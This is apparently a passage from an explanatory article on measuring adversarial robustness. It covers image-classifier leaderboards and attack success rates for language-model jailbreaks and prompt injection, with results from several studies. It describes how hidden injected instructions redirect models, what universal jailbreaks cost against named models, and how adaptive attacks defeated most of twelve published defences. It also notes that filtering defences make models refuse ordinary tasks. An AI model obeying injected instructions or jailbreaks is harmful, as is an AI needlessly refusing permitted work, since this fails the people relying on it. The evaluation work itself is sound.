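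If another attack has given a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, RobustBench ranks the model by the lower figure. This keeps the bounds as tight as current knowledge allows, but it means models can be ranked on the results of different attacks. This is why the leading CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 ranked above its MeanSparse version, which would have been first under AutoAttack alone.

These two models differ by 0.61 points, or 61 of the 10,000 images. The difference would be statistically significant in a paired test if the models had different outcomes on fewer than about 940 images, which is plausible because one is a modified copy of the other. The larger uncertainty is how close the bounds are to the models' true robust accuracy. No recorded attack has improved on AutoAttack for the unmodified model, which could mean that AutoAttack's bound is nearly exact or that nobody has yet found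 a stronger attack. The evidence therefore does not prove which model is more robust.

Lower on the list, the gaps are often too small to distinguish the models. The 63rd-ranked model classified six more images correctly under attack than the 64th. That difference could be statistically significant in a paired test only if the 63rd-ranked model got right every image that the 64th did.

### What a report should state

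For someone else to compare a robust accuracy with their own, the report should give:

- the exact model, with its weights and any preprocessing that forms part of the defence
- the norm, the threshold and the scale of the pixel values
- the test set, the number of images attacked, how the evaluator chose them, and a list of which ones they were
- whether the percentage is a share of all those images or only of the ones the model classified correctly when clean
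- clean accuracy on the same images
- every attack used, with its software version, loss, step size, rounds and restarts, and whether someone designed it for this model
- whether robust accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped
- for a classifier that uses randomness, the number of draws per image and the scoring rule
- how many models or settings the team compared before choosing this one, and on which images
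- the outcome for each image under each attack

Few papers include the outcome for each image, although 10,000 outcomes at one digit each fit in a ten-kilobyte file. With such files, another researcher could restrict two results to their shared images, run a paired test, or combine the attacks into a tighter bound without rerunning them.

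## Attack success rates for language models

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as a request to help build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them while working for someone else. Researchers usually measure how well models resist these attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or prompt injection scenarios on which the attack succeeds.

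The counting argument from image classification also applies to attack success rates, which count a model's failures instead of its correct answers. A model's true vulnerability is the share of requests on which some allowed input would get it to comply. Each genuine success proves that the model is vulnerable on that request. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on true vulnerability, and one minus the success rate is an upper bound on robustness. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 200 requests, the model is vulnerable on at least 30% of them and robust on at most 70%. If a second attack succeeds on 40 of the others, both bounds become 50%. Neither bound covers requests outside the 200. Unlike with classifiers, there is no need to multiply by clean accuracy, because a request that the model grants without any attack counts as a success.

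### Budgets instead of thresholds

A jailbreak can be a long story that shares almost no words with the original request, so limiting the change with a norm and a threshold is of little use. The threat model instead limits how many attempts, queries, hours or dollars the attacker may use, and specifies whether the attacker sees the model's weights, its internal scores or only its replies. A larger budget, like a larger threshold, can increase true vulnerability but cannot reduce it.

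Measured success rates can fall, however, even when the attacker has more options. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% with conversations, but the rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so allowing conversations should not lower the success rate an attacker can achieve. Either the two tests used different requests, or the conversations missed many weaknesses that single prompts exposed.

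An attack budget can also be measured in money. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI describes running 1,500 attacks against each of four models to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

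A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is available for about $58. The $14,200 is only the cost of one unsuccessful search built from publicly documented techniques.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. As with randomised image defences, a claim of robustness has to say how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds with a fixed chance q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success within k tries is

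$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With q = 2%, this is 2% for one try, 18% for ten and 87% for 100.

The formula holds for a single request, and applying it to the average success rate over many requests usually gives too high a figure. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on each try at each of 100 requests. After 100 tries at each, it will have succeeded on about 87 of them. If it instead always succeeds on two requests and never on the other 98, the average success rate for one try is still 2%, and it stays at 2% after 100 tries.

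Published results usually fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety document released with the model, reports prompt injection success rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. The table also includes figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

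| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

The shortfall suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so evaluators can't calculate the success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one and have to measure both. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from four developers, only Anthropic's showed how success grew with the number of attempts.

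News reports sometimes omit the number of attempts behind an attack success rate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same 2.3% without mentioning the 15 attempts. A reader who mistook it for a single-attempt rate and treated attempts as independent would expect a success rate of about 29% within 15 attempts.

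### One name for several quantities

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say that for a comparison to be meaningful, the rates must estimate quantities that are sensible to compare, and must measure those quantities accurately.

One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, on the same model. The new method got 392 replies per request and needed only one to succeed, while the older method got one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

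Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each harmful request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without a jailbreak, with the model set to reply more randomly than usual. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts per request. The five-point gap is only approximate because the two studies used different judges, but any new method that gets 50 attempts should have to beat repeating the request 50 times.

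In a related experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most randomness settings, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with randomness. Increasing randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to a small chance. These changes nearly canceled out in the single-reply average, but with 49 tries, many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once.

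### Twelve defences tested again

Defences for language models have largely repeated the history of image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add careful instructions to the model's input, while others train the model on known attacks, filter suspicious text, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search.

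Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks that revise each attempt in response to feedback, and held a competition with over 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The next table shows some of the prompt injection results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template, and the automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

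| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Training on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 5% | 96% |
| Marking of trusted text (Spotlighting) | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden second run (MELON) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |

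Without any defence, the upper bound on GPT-5 Mini's robustness is 100% under the fixed attack and 25% under the search. The search is also more effective when it has a description of the defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the description raised its success rate from 76% to 95%.

GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting still has an upper bound of 53%, but this is probably too high. The search ran only once per scenario, without restarts, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini far more often. They also compared the search with the human participants on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 20, while at least one participant succeeded on each of the 29. The upper bound on robustness for those 29 is therefore zero, and so is the true value.

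The competition's success rates per submission look very different. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, although one success is enough to prove the scenario vulnerable. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). The defence probably didn't weaken the model, because rates per submission depend on who takes part, how skilled they are and how often they resubmit.

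A defense that lowers the attack success rate can also make the model less useful. A model that refuses everything, for example, would score 0%. With PIGuard, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%. Evaluators should report the share of ordinary tasks completed next to the attack success rate, just as they report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy.

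Automated attackers now sometimes do better than human ones. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack other models. It succeeded on 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded on a small share of the same set. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so this figure has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues warned about in image defences tested only with the attack used in training. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in the benchmark in the earlier table. The two tests use different kinds of injection, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training, but the 0.05% rate clearly doesn't apply to attacks in general.

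### When the judge is wrong

To measure an attack's success rate on a language model, evaluators have to decide whether each reply really gives the attacker what they wanted. They usually leave this to an automated judge, often another language model. Image classifiers don't need a judge because their answers can be compared directly with the recorded labels.

If the judge misses a real success, the measured attack success rate is too low, so one minus that rate is a looser upper bound on robustness but still a valid one. A false positive, where the judge counts a harmless reply as a success, can push the measured rate above the true vulnerability, and the bound is then no longer valid.

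Let α be the true success rate for single replies, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. The second system's apparent robustness is therefore 40%, below the true 50%.

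Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%.

Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless replies about 40% of the time. Automated attacks increase the risk further because they search for whatever scores well. Nasr and colleagues saw one attack raise its score by exploiting a quirk of the scoring rule, without making meaningful progress against the defence.

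The remedy is to have people check the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did. The replies that the judge marked as failures don't need checking, because missed successes don't invalidate the bound.

People still need a clear rule for what counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test set. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy the test set cited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model does nothing wrong by answering the last two, but the test counts both answers as successful attacks.

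### The model, its safeguards and the setting

A success rate applies only to the system the evaluator attacked. Developers often add filters and other safeguards to a model, and the same model may browse the web in one product and write code in another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of the models working in a web browser without added safeguards. The table compares this test with the benchmark that allows 15 attempts.

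| Model | Browser, no added safeguards | Benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5 has the lowest attack success rate in the browser and the highest in the benchmark. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 have similar rates in the benchmark, but attacks in the browser succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5.

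The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That result applies to the model with its safeguards, so someone who builds a product on the model alone can't rely on it. Even with the safeguards, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the same attacks could succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

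The 3.70% success rate without safeguards may also understate how many scenarios are vulnerable. No whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives that percentage, so if the test used the same 129, the figure is probably the share of individual attempts that succeeded. A scenario in which one attempt in ten succeeds would then count as only a tenth of a vulnerable scenario, even though one success shows that it is vulnerable.
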